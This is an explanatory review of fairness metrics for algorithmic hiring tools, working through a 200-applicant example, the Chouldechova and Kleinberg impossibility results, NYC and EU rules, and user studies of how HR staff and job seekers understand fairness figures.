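# How Hiring Managers and Other Non-Technical People Understand Fairness Trade-offs in Algorithmic Decision Tools: Methods and Findings of User Studies

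## Fairness metrics, why they conflict, and who has to read them

Algorithmic decision tools are computer programs that score, rank or screen people. In hiring, they match job seekers to vacancies, filter CVs and rank candidates for a recruiter. A fairness metric is a number that compares how such a tool treats different groups or similar individuals. Computer scientists have proposed more than fifty of these metrics, as Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*. A tool usually cannot satisfy all of them at once, so somebody has to choose which ones to prioritise.

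That choice is partly a value judgment, and the people best placed to make it often cannot interpret the fairness figures. Verheyden and colleagues are referring to HR employees, who know the work, and job seekers, who are affected by the result. Both are usually non-technical stakeholders, meaning people who use, oversee or are affected by a decision tool and have no training in machine learning or statistics. The job seeker is also a decision subject, the person about whom the tool decides. Researchers run user studies to find out what non-technical stakeholders understand, prefer and do when they see fairness figures. Understanding those studies requires knowing what the metrics are and why they conflict.

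### One tool, 200 applicants

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. For both sexes, a screening tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and mistakenly selects 10% of the unqualified ones.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, selected | 48 | 24 |
| Qualified, rejected | 12 | 6 |
| Unqualified, selected | 4 | 7 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 36 | 63 |
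| Selected in all | 52 | 31 |

A group's base rate is the share of its members who count as qualified in the data, here 60% for men and 30% for women. Nearly all the conflict between fairness metrics comes from the gap between these rates.

The simplest metrics don't take qualifications into account. A group's selection rate is the number of people the tool selects divided by the number who applied. The rate is 52% for men and 31% for women. Demographic parity, which many papers call statistical parity, requires equal selection rates, or P(selected | man) = P(selected | woman), where P(A | B) means the share of B who are A. The tool falls short of parity by 21 percentage points. The gap would look smaller on the dashboard that Verheyden and colleagues built, which compares each group with the average rate. The average here is 41.5%, so women would be only 10.5 points below it.

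The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, here 31/52, or 0.60. The best-known threshold for it is the four-fifths rule in the US federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. Under this rule, agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection practice disadvantages a group, whatever the employer intended. The tool would have to select 42 women instead of 31 to meet the threshold. The rule is rough, since with ten applicants in each group, one more rejection can lower the ratio from 0.8 to 0.6.

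Equal opportunity requires a tool to select qualified people at the same rate in every group: P(selected | qualified, man) = P(selected | qualified, woman). This tool does, selecting 48 of 60 qualified men and 24 of 30 qualified women, or 80% of each. Equalized odds also requires equal selection rates for unqualified people: P(selected | unqualified, man) = P(selected | unqualified, woman). The tool meets that too, selecting 4 of 40 unqualified men and 7 of 70 unqualified women, or 10% of each. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise it as meeting equalized odds, even though it fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin.

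Calibration requires that people with the same score be equally likely to be qualified, whatever their group: P(qualified | score s, man) = P(qualified | score s, woman), for every score s. A yes-or-no tool has only two scores, "selected" and "rejected". Of the 52 selected men, 48 are qualified (92%), compared with 24 of the 31 selected women (77%). Of the 48 rejected men, 12 are qualified (25%), compared with 6 of the 69 rejected women (9%). A recruiter who knew this would have some reason to trust the tool's recommendation of a man more than its recommendation of a woman, even though the tool makes each kind of mistake at the same rate for both groups.

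The definitions so far concern averages over groups. *It's the most fair thing to do* (Sarkar and Liem, 2024), a study of how hiring professionals see five such definitions, explains that group metrics guarantee fairness only on average. Individual fairness requires a tool to treat similar people similarly. One formal version is |score(a) − score(b)| ≤ d(a, b), which means that the scores of two applicants may differ by no more than the applicants themselves differ, on some agreed measure of distance d. Agreeing on d is the hard part, because it requires deciding, for example, whether a two-year career break makes two candidates less alike.

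Developers often settle for a related measure called consistency. For each applicant, they find the k most similar applicants and calculate the share who got the same result, then average these shares across all applicants. If four of an applicant's five nearest neighbours got the same result, that applicant's consistency is 0.8. The six qualified women whom the tool rejected could easily lower the average. If their CVs are nearly identical to those of the 24 it selected, similar people have received different results, even though equalized odds still holds.

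Counterfactual fairness requires a person's result to stay the same if only their group membership had been different: result(applicant as a woman) = result(same applicant as a man). The dashboard of Verheyden and colleagues reports the share of candidates whose recommendation would flip. If it flipped for ten of the 200 applicants, the share would be 5%. The table of counts isn't enough to calculate this share, so an analyst has to decide what to alter in the records and run the tool again. If the analyst changes only the entry for gender, the record may still reveal it through a first name, a women's football team or maternity leave. Stricter versions use a causal model to change those details as well.

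### Why the metrics collide

The low impact ratio was unavoidable once the tool met equalized odds. If q is the share of qualified people the tool selects, u is the share of unqualified people it selects, and p is a group's base rate, then the group's selection rate is u + p(q − u). For men that gives 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.52, and for women 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.31. When base rates differ, the two selection rates can match only if q = u, which means the tool selects unqualified people as often as qualified ones and does no better than random selection.

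Calibration also conflicts with equalized odds, under conditions set out in two well-known theorems. Both theorems are part of a debate about COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black people high-risk far more often than white people. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk label meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. The two sides were using different metrics, and the theorems showed that a better-designed score could not simply have satisfied both metrics.

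Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), started from an identity. Let v be the share of selected people who are qualified. Then, in any group,

u = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × q.

This equation follows from the definitions of its terms. The first factor is the number of qualified people per unqualified person in the group, and the second is the number of unqualified people selected per qualified person selected. For the men it gives 60/40 × 4/48 × 0.80 = 0.10, which matches the counts. If "selected" must mean the same for women as for men, v is 92% for both. With q still at 80%, u for the women must then be 30/70 × 4/48 × 0.80, or about 0.03, so the tool would select 24 qualified women and 2 unqualified ones. Equal opportunity would still hold, but an unqualified man would be three and a half times as likely to be selected as an unqualified woman. Chouldechova's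 general result follows. If base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, so that a tool that finds qualified people also selects some unqualified ones, then v, q and u cannot all be equal across groups.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that scores can meet three fairness conditions at once only if the groups' base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect. The first condition is calibration within each group, which means that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are qualified, and likewise for every other score. The second is that qualified people have the same average score in every group, and the third is that unqualified people do too.

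In the core of the proof, y is the average score of qualified people and x is the average score of unqualified people. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). The multiplier p/(1 − p) is 1.5 for the men and 0.43 for the women. The same x and y can satisfy both groups' equations only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means every qualified person scores 1 and every unqualified person scores 0. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

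How much this matters depends on the gap in base rates. If 50 of the women had been qualified instead of 30, the same tool would have selected 45 women. The impact ratio would have been 0.87, which is above the threshold. Of those selected, 89% of the women and 92% of the men would have been qualified, so few people would object to either difference.

### What a metric costs in accuracy

A metric can also conflict with accuracy, the share of all applicants whom the tool sorts correctly. The original tool sorts 171 of the 200 correctly, or 85.5%. Suppose the employer wants demographic parity and raises the number of women selected to 52. Only 30 women are qualified, so at least 22 of the women selected would be unqualified. In the best case, which is optimistic, the tool selects all 30 qualified women and sorts 162 applicants correctly, and accuracy falls to 81%. If the employer instead filled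 the 21 extra places by drawing at random from the 69 women the tool had rejected, about two of the 21 would be qualified, and accuracy would drop to about 77%.

The next table compares the original tool with that best case, with the tool that selects 24 qualified and 2 unqualified women, and with a tool that never errs. In each pair of figures, the men's figure comes first.

| | Original tool | Equal selection rates, best case | "Selected" means the same for both | Perfect tool |
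|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number selected | 52 / 31 | 52 / 52 | 52 / 26 | 60 / 30 |
| Impact ratio | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qualified people selected | 80% / 80% | 80% / 100% | 80% / 80% | 100% / 100% |
| Unqualified people selected | 10% / 10% | 10% / 31% | 10% / 3% | 0% / 0% |
| Selected people who are qualified | 92% / 77% | 92% / 58% | 92% / 92% | 100% / 100% |
| Accuracy | 85.5% | 81% | 88% | 100% |

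Better prediction can resolve the conflict between equalized odds and calibration, because a perfect tool meets both, but it does not resolve the conflict with demographic parity. The perfect tool has an impact ratio of 0.50, lower than the flawed tool's. An employer who forced equal selection rates on it would make at least 30 wrong decisions among the 200 applicants, reducing accuracy from 100% to at most 85%.

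Someone choosing between equalized odds and calibration is therefore choosing between two ideas of fair treatment, and neither is necessarily more accurate. (The tool that selects 26 women breaks equalized odds and is more accurate than the original.) With demographic parity, the person also has to decide how many wrong decisions to accept in exchange. Demographic parity also reduces individual fairness. In the best case with 52 women, the tool selects 31% of the unqualified women and 10% of the unqualified men, so an applicant's sex can decide the outcome between two equally qualified people. A person's view on one of these trade-offs is poor evidence of their views on the others, and preferences also seem to vary with the setting. Among the earlier studies that Sarkar and Liem review, people favoured demographic parity in one and calibration in another, which was about lending.

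### What "qualified" hides

The arithmetic above treats "qualified" as a fact about each applicant. In real data, the label is more likely to be a manager's old performance rating or a record of whom the company hired last time, and hiring professionals have their own reasons to distrust it. A biased label can hide a tool's bias. Suppose that 30 of the 70 women labelled unqualified could in fact do the job, but earlier managers had underrated them. The tool selects 10% of people with that label, so it selects three of these 30 women. In total, 60 women are capable, as many as the men, but the tool has selected only 27 of them, or 45%, compared with 80% of the capable men. Equalized odds still holds when measured against the recorded labels, so the impact ratio of 0.60, which looked like the cruder measure, would have been the better warning.

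This makes it reasonable to prefer demographic parity despite its lower accuracy, since the 81% figure counts as errors the women whose labels may be unfair. An employer with good evidence that the labels are sound can reasonably prefer not to use it.

Employers also lack data on the people they reject. Checking equal opportunity requires knowing how many qualified people the tool turned away, which in the example was 12 men and 6 women. The organisational professionals whom Sarkar and Liem interviewed before their main study said they could not monitor what happened to rejected candidates afterwards, and European data protection law does not let an organisation keep applicants' information without consent. Sarkar and Liem therefore left out every fairness definition that depends on wrongly rejected candidates. A company can compute selection rates and impact ratios immediately, and once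 the people it selected have worked there for some months, it may learn what share of them turned out well, but it could not calculate the 80% in the example.

### Who has to read the figures

Data scientists usually decide which metric to apply and which attribute, such as age or gender, defines the groups. Most fairness software is also made for them. Verheyden and colleagues list Fairlearn, Aequitas, AI Fairness 360 and the What-If Tool, all toolkits for people who already know what a selection rate is. The people who later have to read the figures may not know this. Recruiters work with a hiring tool's output every day, and HR managers may have to decide whether to buy the tool based on vendors' claims. Sarkar and Liem point out that vendors advertise that they remove bias but tend not to explain how. They also cite interviews with HR managers in which some organisations had taken legal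 advice before adopting a tool, but very few had looked into its data, target variable or validation. Job seekers generally see the least information about the tool.

In New York City, though, some of the figures are public. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers must publish the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity and each combination of the two, though an auditor may leave out a category with under 2% of the data. The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) ties the calculation to the section of the federal guidelines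 that contains the four-fifths rule. In the example of the 200 applicants, the employer's website would have to show the ratio of 0.60 for women, but nothing about who was qualified. The law does not require the employer to act on a low ratio, although anti-discrimination law still applies. The State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The federal benchmark may also disappear. In October 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines, most likely the ones that contain the four-fifths rule, Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

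European Union law requires more of the reader. The AI Act treats recruitment tools as high-risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. Under Article 14, in the Commission's consolidated text, providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them understand their capacities and limits, interpret their output correctly, stay alert to automation bias (the habit of relying on a machine too readily) and override them. Under Article 26, also on the Commission's site, employers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell applicants that such a system is in use. Neither article names a fairness metric. These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the starting date for hiring tools to 2 December 2027, and the European Parliament's *AI Act*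 (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason. The rules will cover tools already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly, except that public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030.

Interpreting a fairness metric correctly is only part of what a person might do with it. Suppose a recruiter sees an impact ratio of 0.60. She may be able to answer questions about how the ratio is calculated, which is objective understanding. She may say that she finds it clear, which is subjective understanding and can be mistaken. She may or may not think it is the right test for hiring. She may notice from it that women fare worse, or judge the tool unfair for some other reason, and she may still invite the same candidates as before. None of these guarantees the next, so researchers have to measure each one they want to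 know about.

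## Testing whether people understand a fairness metric

Measuring objective understanding requires questions with right answers, and few researchers have asked people such questions about fairness metrics. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) is still the most thorough attempt. It surveyed lay people online about demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds.

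### Turning a metric into questions

Most people without technical training would not understand a formula, so Saha and colleagues gave them a scenario, such as a manager deciding who should get job offers, and stated the metric as a rule that the manager had to follow. For demographic parity, the manager had to make offers to the same proportion of male applicants as of female applicants. Participants didn't need to know the metric's name, but to answer the questions they had to work out consequences that the rule didn't state.

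For a true/false item stating that the rule always allows the manager to make offers only to the most qualified applicants, the correct answer is "false." In the earlier example, 60 men and 30 women among the 200 applicants are qualified. If the manager has 90 offers and makes them to the 90 qualified people, 60% of the men and 30% of the women get offers, which breaks the rule. To obey it, the manager must make 45 offers to men and 45 to women. Only 30 women are qualified, so at least 15 offers go to unqualified women, and at least 15 qualified men get none.

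The item is useful because someone who takes the rule to mean "ignore sex and hire the best" will answer "true". Its weakness is the word "always", which means a single counterexample makes the statement false. Someone who understands the rule but skims over that word may think of a case with equal base rates, where hiring exactly the qualified people satisfies the rule, and wrongly answer "true".

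The group sizes in a question also affect which misunderstandings it can reveal. If 100 men and 100 women apply, demographic parity requires the same number of offers for each group, so the question can't identify someone who thinks the rule always requires equal numbers. If 150 men and 50 women apply and there are 40 offers, the rule requires 30 for men and 10 for women, but someone with that misunderstanding would answer 20 and 20. Verheyden and colleagues switched to unequal group sizes in their dashboard's examples after a pilot participant misread a calculation.

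Researchers catch many such problems in trial interviews. They give a draft of the test to a few people like the intended participants, who say aloud how they read each question and how they chose an answer. If someone gives the right answer for a wrong reason, or a wrong answer despite sound reasoning, the researchers reword the question. Saha and colleagues held nine of these interviews, within the five to fifteen that survey methodologists usually advise.

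Interviews about child welfare software in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) show why comprehension tests are needed. When asked about demographic parity and equalized odds, some participants thought they were being asked whether meeting the metric was enough to make a tool fair. Others thought they were being asked whether a tool had to meet the metric to be fair, or whether someone should force the tool to meet it. Two people with the same view of a metric could therefore give opposite answers. Comprehension tests avoid part of this problem because their questions are about what a stated rule permits and don't use the word "fair".

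Guessing is harder to avoid, since random answers to true/false questions are right half the time on average. In *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2019) used money to discourage guessing in a test about bail decisions. Participants earned $0.20 for a right answer and $0.05 for "I don't know", so guessing paid more only if they had a better than one in four chance of being right. Multiple-choice questions also let people recognise an answer they could not have given themselves. Verheyden and colleagues tested understanding of the impact ratio both ways. Of the 40 people who picked its correct meaning from a list, 16 scored zero for explaining it in their own words.

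### Checking that the questions belong together

Adding up someone's right answers makes sense only if the questions measure the same thing. The usual check is Cronbach's alpha, which relies on a simple pattern. If the questions all depend on one ability, people who get one right tend to get the others right, and total scores spread out widely. If the questions have nothing to do with each other, each person's successes and failures tend to cancel out, and totals bunch in the middle. For a test of k questions,

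alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of the total scores),

where variance is a measure of how far scores spread around their average.

Suppose a test has nine questions and half the participants get each one right. Each question then has a variance of 0.25, and the nine variances add up to 2.25. If the answers are unrelated, the total scores also have a variance of 2.25, and alpha is 0. If half the participants get everything right and the other half get everything wrong, every total is 9 or 0, the variance of the totals is 20.25, and alpha is 9/8 × (1 − 2.25/20.25) = 1. Researchers commonly accept an alpha of 0.70 or more.

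When alpha is low, researchers look for the questions responsible by computing each question's item-total correlation, which measures how closely success on that question goes with the score on the rest of the test. A question with a correlation below about 0.3 is a candidate for removal. A negative correlation means that people who did better on the rest of the test were more likely to get the question wrong, often because of confusing wording or a mistake in the answer key.

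Neither statistic can prove that the questions measure understanding of a fairness metric. Alpha could be excellent for nine questions that all depended on careful reading or on comfort with fractions.

### What Saha and colleagues found

In Study 1, 147 people answered nine questions about demographic parity, set in one of three contexts: hiring, an art project or employee awards. The average score was 6.2 out of 9 (69%). Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer related questions, was 0.71, just above the usual minimum. With nine questions, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.21 between questions. The test was therefore reliable enough to compare groups, but not to certify that a particular HR manager understands the metric.

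The average participant scored 69%, getting almost three of the nine questions about demographic parity wrong. That is respectable for people who had just learned the rule, but demographic parity is the simplest of the metrics tested.

Study 2 kept only the hiring scenario and divided 349 people among four rules.

| Rule | What must be equal for men and women |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants who get an offer |
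| Equal opportunity, false-negative version | Share of qualified applicants who get no offer |
| Equal opportunity, false-positive version | Share of unqualified applicants who get an offer |
| Equalized odds | Both of the shares used in the equal opportunity rules |

A false negative is a qualified applicant whom the manager turns down, and a false positive is an unqualified applicant who gets an offer. Only the false-negative version matches the usual definition of equal opportunity, which requires qualified people in each group to get offers at the same rate. If 20% of qualified people in each group get no offer, 80% in each group do. Equalized odds requires the false-positive version as well.

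Saha and colleagues removed the questions that didn't work, then scored each participant from 0 to 1 by the share of the remaining questions they answered correctly. The average score was 0.53. Guessing would give a score of around 0.5 on true/false questions, so this average doesn't show that people understood about half of what the rules meant.

Saha and colleagues then used regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. A bachelor's degree added 0.14 to the score, and the false-negative rule lowered it by 0.11 compared with demographic parity.

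The 0.14 gap is between graduates and people who did not finish high school, which is of limited use to an employer. Employers are more likely to want to know whether an HR manager with a degree reads an audit better than a recruiter without a degree, or whether a short course would help. The reason for the gap is unclear. More educated people may be better at thinking through the consequences of a rule, or they may just have more practice with written tests. If practice explains the gap, showing people the rule in another form, for example with a picture of the applicants, might narrow it.

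Participants in both studies also reported how they had arrived at their answers. In Study 1, people who had applied their own idea of fairness instead of the rule scored lower. In Study 2, only those who had mixed the rule with their own ideas scored significantly lower. Some of these participants may have used their own views because they didn't understand the rule, while others may have understood it but disagreed with it. Someone who believes that jobs should always go to the most qualified people might answer "true" to the item about the 90 offers because they think it should be true. Both groups would be scored as failing to understand the rule, but an explanation would help only the first.

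### Is one metric harder than another?

The comparison between the four rules is the weakest part of the study. When Saha and colleagues pooled the answers from all four groups, alpha was only 0.38. In a nine-question test, that would mean an average correlation between questions of about 0.06, so knowing that someone got one question right would barely help predict whether they got another right.

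One likely reason is that the difficulty of a question depends on the rule. Under demographic parity, the case of the 90 offers was enough to show that the true/false statement was false. That case isn't a counterexample under the false-negative rule, because the manager can make offers to exactly the 90 qualified people, leaving no qualified man or woman without one. The statement is still false, but seeing why takes more work, because participants have to think of a case with fewer offers. Suppose there are 45 offers, and the 45 strongest applicants are 40 men and 5 women. Making offers to them would leave a third of the qualified men and five-sixths of the qualified women without offers.

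Saha and colleagues dealt with the low alpha by dropping questions separately for each rule, which left four questions for the false-negative version. This is reasonable for comparing people who saw the same rule, but it undermines comparisons between rules because participants were scored on different sets of questions. Suppose that 90%, 60%, 50%, 40% and 40% of participants answer five questions correctly. The average score is 0.56. If the researchers drop the easiest question, the average falls to 0.475, even though participants understand the rule just as well. That drop of 0.085 is most of the 0.11 by which the false-negative version supposedly lowered scores.

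On a four-question test, each question is worth 0.25, so a difference of 0.11 is less than half a question. Short tests are also less reliable. If the average correlation between questions stays at 0.21, as in Study 1, cutting the test from nine questions to four lowers alpha from 0.71 to about 0.52. When researchers choose which questions to keep by looking at participants' answers, they will keep some by chance, so a shortened test needs a trial on new people.

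Equalized odds contains the false-negative rule and adds another condition, so it should be at least as hard to understand. Yet only the false-negative version scored reliably lower than demographic parity. Differences between the tests could explain this, as could the wording, because "qualified applicants who get no offer" makes readers keep track of a negative. None of the four conditions tested the same rule in its positive form, with equal shares of qualified people getting offers. If people found that version easy, the problem would be how Saha and colleagues phrased equal opportunity, and an employer could fix it by rewording the rule.

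Later papers state the finding more firmly and apply it to a different metric. *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024), a survey of preferences in several countries, cites Saha and colleagues as showing that equalized odds is hard for non-experts to understand. *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024) presents as established that equalized odds is harder to understand than demographic parity, mainly because people are less familiar with false-negative and false-positive rates. This claim is plausible, but Study 2 is poor evidence for it.

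### Do people dislike a rule once they understand it?

Saha and colleagues also found that people who understood a rule better tended to like it less. This could matter for surveys that ask the public to choose a metric, because approval might depend on misunderstanding. For example, demographic parity sounds like equal treatment to people who have not noticed the 15 qualified men who get nothing.

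The link is tiny, however. The correlation between understanding and liking was about −0.11, where −1 would mean that the people who understood the rule best always liked it least. Squaring it gives about 0.01, so differences in understanding account for roughly 1% of the differences in liking. With 349 people, this correlation barely passes the usual test for statistical significance.

An unreliable test can make a real correlation look smaller than it is, and the standard correction is to divide the correlation by the square root of the test's reliability. Using the pooled alpha of 0.38 as a pessimistic estimate of reliability changes −0.11 to only about −0.18, assuming that people reported their liking accurately. The correlation also does not show that learning what a rule means turns people against it, since Saha and colleagues did not teach the rule to some participants and compare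 them with others. Education, for example, might affect both understanding and liking. Anyone surveying preferences still has good reason to test comprehension, because people who misread a rule are not giving their opinion of the actual rule. But these figures give little reason to expect that a better-informed public would reject the metrics.

### Later tests, and whether people see that metrics conflict

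The only scored test of whether people understand fairness metrics since Saha and colleagues' work appears to be the one that Verheyden and colleagues built for their hiring dashboard in 2026. They do not cite Saha and colleagues, and they write that no validated questionnaire for this purpose exists. That claim is slightly too strong, because Saha and colleagues did check their questions on demographic parity in Study 1, but it is fair for the other metrics. The two tests share few questions or metrics, so their scores can't show whether public understanding has changed since 2020.

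Other studies touch on whether people understand fairness metrics but don't test it directly. Sarkar and Liem report that hiring professionals understood many of the fairness definitions well, but they mainly studied the professionals' opinions of those definitions. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) gave 30 people a text, dialogue or interactive explanation of the AMS algorithm, which Austria's employment service developed to assess job seekers. The participants then did two tasks and discussed the algorithm's use in society. The researchers treated the ability to discuss its fairness as a sign of understanding. That is a sensible way to study how well people understand a particular algorithm, but a person could do well without having heard of a selection rate.

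No published study seems to have tested directly whether lay people understand that two fairness metrics can conflict. This is a serious gap, because someone who doesn't know about the conflict will see no reason to choose between them. Verheyden and colleagues came closest, with an open-ended question about whether using several metrics has any advantage over using one. Participants could earn one of its two marks by writing that a tool can't do its best on all metrics at once, but also by writing that a single overall metric can't capture everything. They report no separate result for this question.

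The older test by Yu and colleagues did measure understanding of trade-offs, in this case two that arise in software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. One was between detaining people who would not have reoffended and releasing people who would. The other was between the total number of errors and the gap in errors between groups. The researchers recruited participants through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the 286 who passed an attention check. Some saw an interactive display with the software's errors in a four-part table, some saw the same information as text, and some went straight to the questions.

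People who saw no display answered 63% of the questions on basic concepts correctly, but only 37% of those on trade-offs. The table raised the trade-off score to 56% and the text to 66%, but the difference between the two displays was not statistically significant. People who saw a display did not rate their own understanding significantly higher than those who saw none.

Only two of the six questions were about trade-offs, so these percentages are rough. They suggest that people can know what each type of error is without realising that reducing one may increase the other, and that a brief demonstration helps. It is unclear whether a demonstration would also help people understand conflicts between fairness metrics. People can see the trade-off between errors by moving a threshold and watching one kind fall while the other rises, but the conflict between metrics arises from base rates, which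 they have to know about before the conflict makes sense.

A test question about it would be easy to write. Researchers could give participants the base rates from the example of the 200 applicants and the shares of qualified and unqualified people the tool selects. They could then ask whether the tool selects equal shares of men and women, and whether it could do so without changing any of those figures. The answer to both is no. A question about equalized odds and calibration would take more preparation, because participants would first have to understand calibration, which neither Saha and colleagues nor Verheyden and colleagues tested.

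## Feeling informed, being informed, and spotting a bias

Comprehension tests are slow to write and tiring to take, so an employer might want a quicker measure. It could ask HR staff whether they understand a tool's fairness figures (subjective understanding), or check whether they can use the figures to name the group that the tool treats worst (bias spotting). Verheyden and colleagues compared both measures with a scored comprehension test when they evaluated FairAware, their hiring dashboard, with 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers. Participants' confidence in their understanding was a poor guide to their test scores. Most participants could name the worst-treated group, even though the typical test score was below 50%.

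### The dashboard

FairAware displays the fairness of a program that suggests vacancies to job seekers. Bias in this case means that some groups hear about fewer suitable jobs, since the program does not screen CVs or rank candidates. Verheyden and colleagues made up data on 10,000 candidates and 34 vacancies, and added disparities that HR employees had described to them in interviews. Women in the data have two fewer skills on average, and so do candidates aged 54 or over. The program matches people to vacancies by skill, so both groups get fewer suggestions.

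Fifteen people, including inclusion experts, HR employees and a job seeker, helped with the design. They repeatedly asked to run their own searches as well as see ready-made results. The home page therefore lists the three groups with the worst results and lets users look up any other group, such as women aged 18 to 33. For each group it shows the impact ratio, consistency, "group balance" (its version of demographic parity) and "what-if fairness" (counterfactual fairness).

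The dashboard also combines the four metrics into an overall fairness score. It converts each metric to a common scale on which higher is fairer, multiplies it by a weight that the user sets with a slider, and adds up the results. The weights can change which group looks worst, as in this invented example:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Group balance, converted | 60 | 85 |
| Impact ratio, converted | 60 | 85 |
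| Consistency, converted | 95 | 65 |
| What-if fairness, converted | 95 | 70 |
| Overall score with equal weights | 77.5 | 76.25 |
| Overall score with 40% on each of the top two metrics and 10% on each of the others | 67 | 81.5 |

Group B is slightly worse off with equal weights, and group A is much worse off with the other weights. Returning to equal weights raises group A's score from 67 to 77.5, although the program treats everyone exactly as before. Two of the five people Verheyden and colleagues interviewed about the prototype misread the score, and one wondered whether 77% meant that 77 out of 100 people got fair treatment.

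A separate page shows a causal graph. Its lines connect seven attributes, such as age and work experience, to each other and to the score for how well a candidate fits a vacancy. Thicker lines mean stronger relationships. Someone who finds a bias against people with little experience could use the graph to see whether gender might explain it.

### The tasks and the test

Participants clicked through a nine-minute tutorial, took the test, spent about 17 minutes on three tasks and then took the same test again. In the first task, they chose the attribute they considered most important and wrote down which group experienced the most bias on it. Next, they set the weights to match their own idea of a fair policy. Finally, they looked for another attribute that might have influenced the bias they had found. Verheyden and colleagues report a success rate only for naming the group in the first task.

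The test has nine questions worth 12.5 marks. Fact questions (16% of the marks) cover definitions, such as what an impact ratio of 0.75 means. In simulation questions (36%), participants predict the dashboard's behaviour, such as what happens to the overall score if a group's balance worsens from 1.3% to −20%. In articulation questions (48%), participants explain in their own words, for example, how the dashboard arrives at a score of 78%.

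The marks are less evenly spread when sorted by subject. The overall score and the reasons for using several metrics account for 72% of them, the definitions of metrics for 16% and the causal graph for 12%. A low result therefore mostly means that someone has not understood FairAware. An HR manager reading a published New York audit needs to understand the impact ratio but not the overall score.

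The median score was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% after them, a rise of less than half a mark. The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.041), but it is weak evidence that using the dashboard teaches people much. Participants had already finished the tutorial when they first took the test, they answered the same questions both times, and no comparison group took the test twice without doing the tasks in between. Knowledge of the impact ratio hardly changed. After the tasks, 43 people picked its correct meaning from a list, up from 40, and 28 explained it fully, down from 29.

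Answers to the two questions on the impact ratio also agree surprisingly little. Of the 40 people who picked the right meaning in the first test, 18 got full marks for explaining the ratio in writing, as did 11 of the 30 who had not picked it. The marking scheme may be partly responsible, because people could get full marks without knowing what 0.75 means. They earned half the marks for writing that the ratio concerns groups and the other half for writing that it compares a group with the most privileged one. The ratio is also easy to get backwards. Verheyden and colleagues write in their discussion that a high impact ratio indicates unfairness, but by their own definition a low one does.

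### Confidence and test scores

Before the tasks, participants rated how comfortable they were with fairness metrics, statistics and graphs. Afterward, they rated their own understanding by agreeing or disagreeing with four statements. The table shows how each comfort rating correlated with self-rated understanding and with scores on the second test.

| | Self-rated understanding | Test result |
|---|---|---|
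| Comfort with fairness metrics | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Comfort with graphs | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Comfort with statistics | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Mental workload during the tasks | −0.43 | −0.17 |

Self-rated understanding and test results correlated at only 0.26, and with 70 people, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.03 and 0.47. People who felt familiar with fairness metrics were clearly more confident that they understood the dashboard (a correlation of 0.51), but they understood it only slightly better, if at all (0.20). The difference between these last two correlations is more certain, with a p-value of about 0.02 on a standard test for comparing two correlations from the same people.

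Verheyden and colleagues call these comfort ratings "familiarity" and warn that the "experts" who end up using such a tool may be most at risk of unwarranted confidence, but they did not measure expertise. Participants reported how comfortable they felt and, later, how well they felt they understood, so a generally self-assured person would score high on both. To test whether experience leads to false confidence, researchers would have to record what participants had done with fairness metrics.

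The statements about understanding have a similar problem. Two concern following or predicting the system. The other two concern knowing how to use it, and one of those includes an admission that the user doesn't know exactly how the system works. Someone who could not explain consistency might truthfully agree with that statement. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023), a conceptual paper on explainable AI, predicts that people will misjudge their comprehension of a thing more than their ability to do something with it. Combining comprehension and ability in one scale makes it hard to tell which one participants misjudged.

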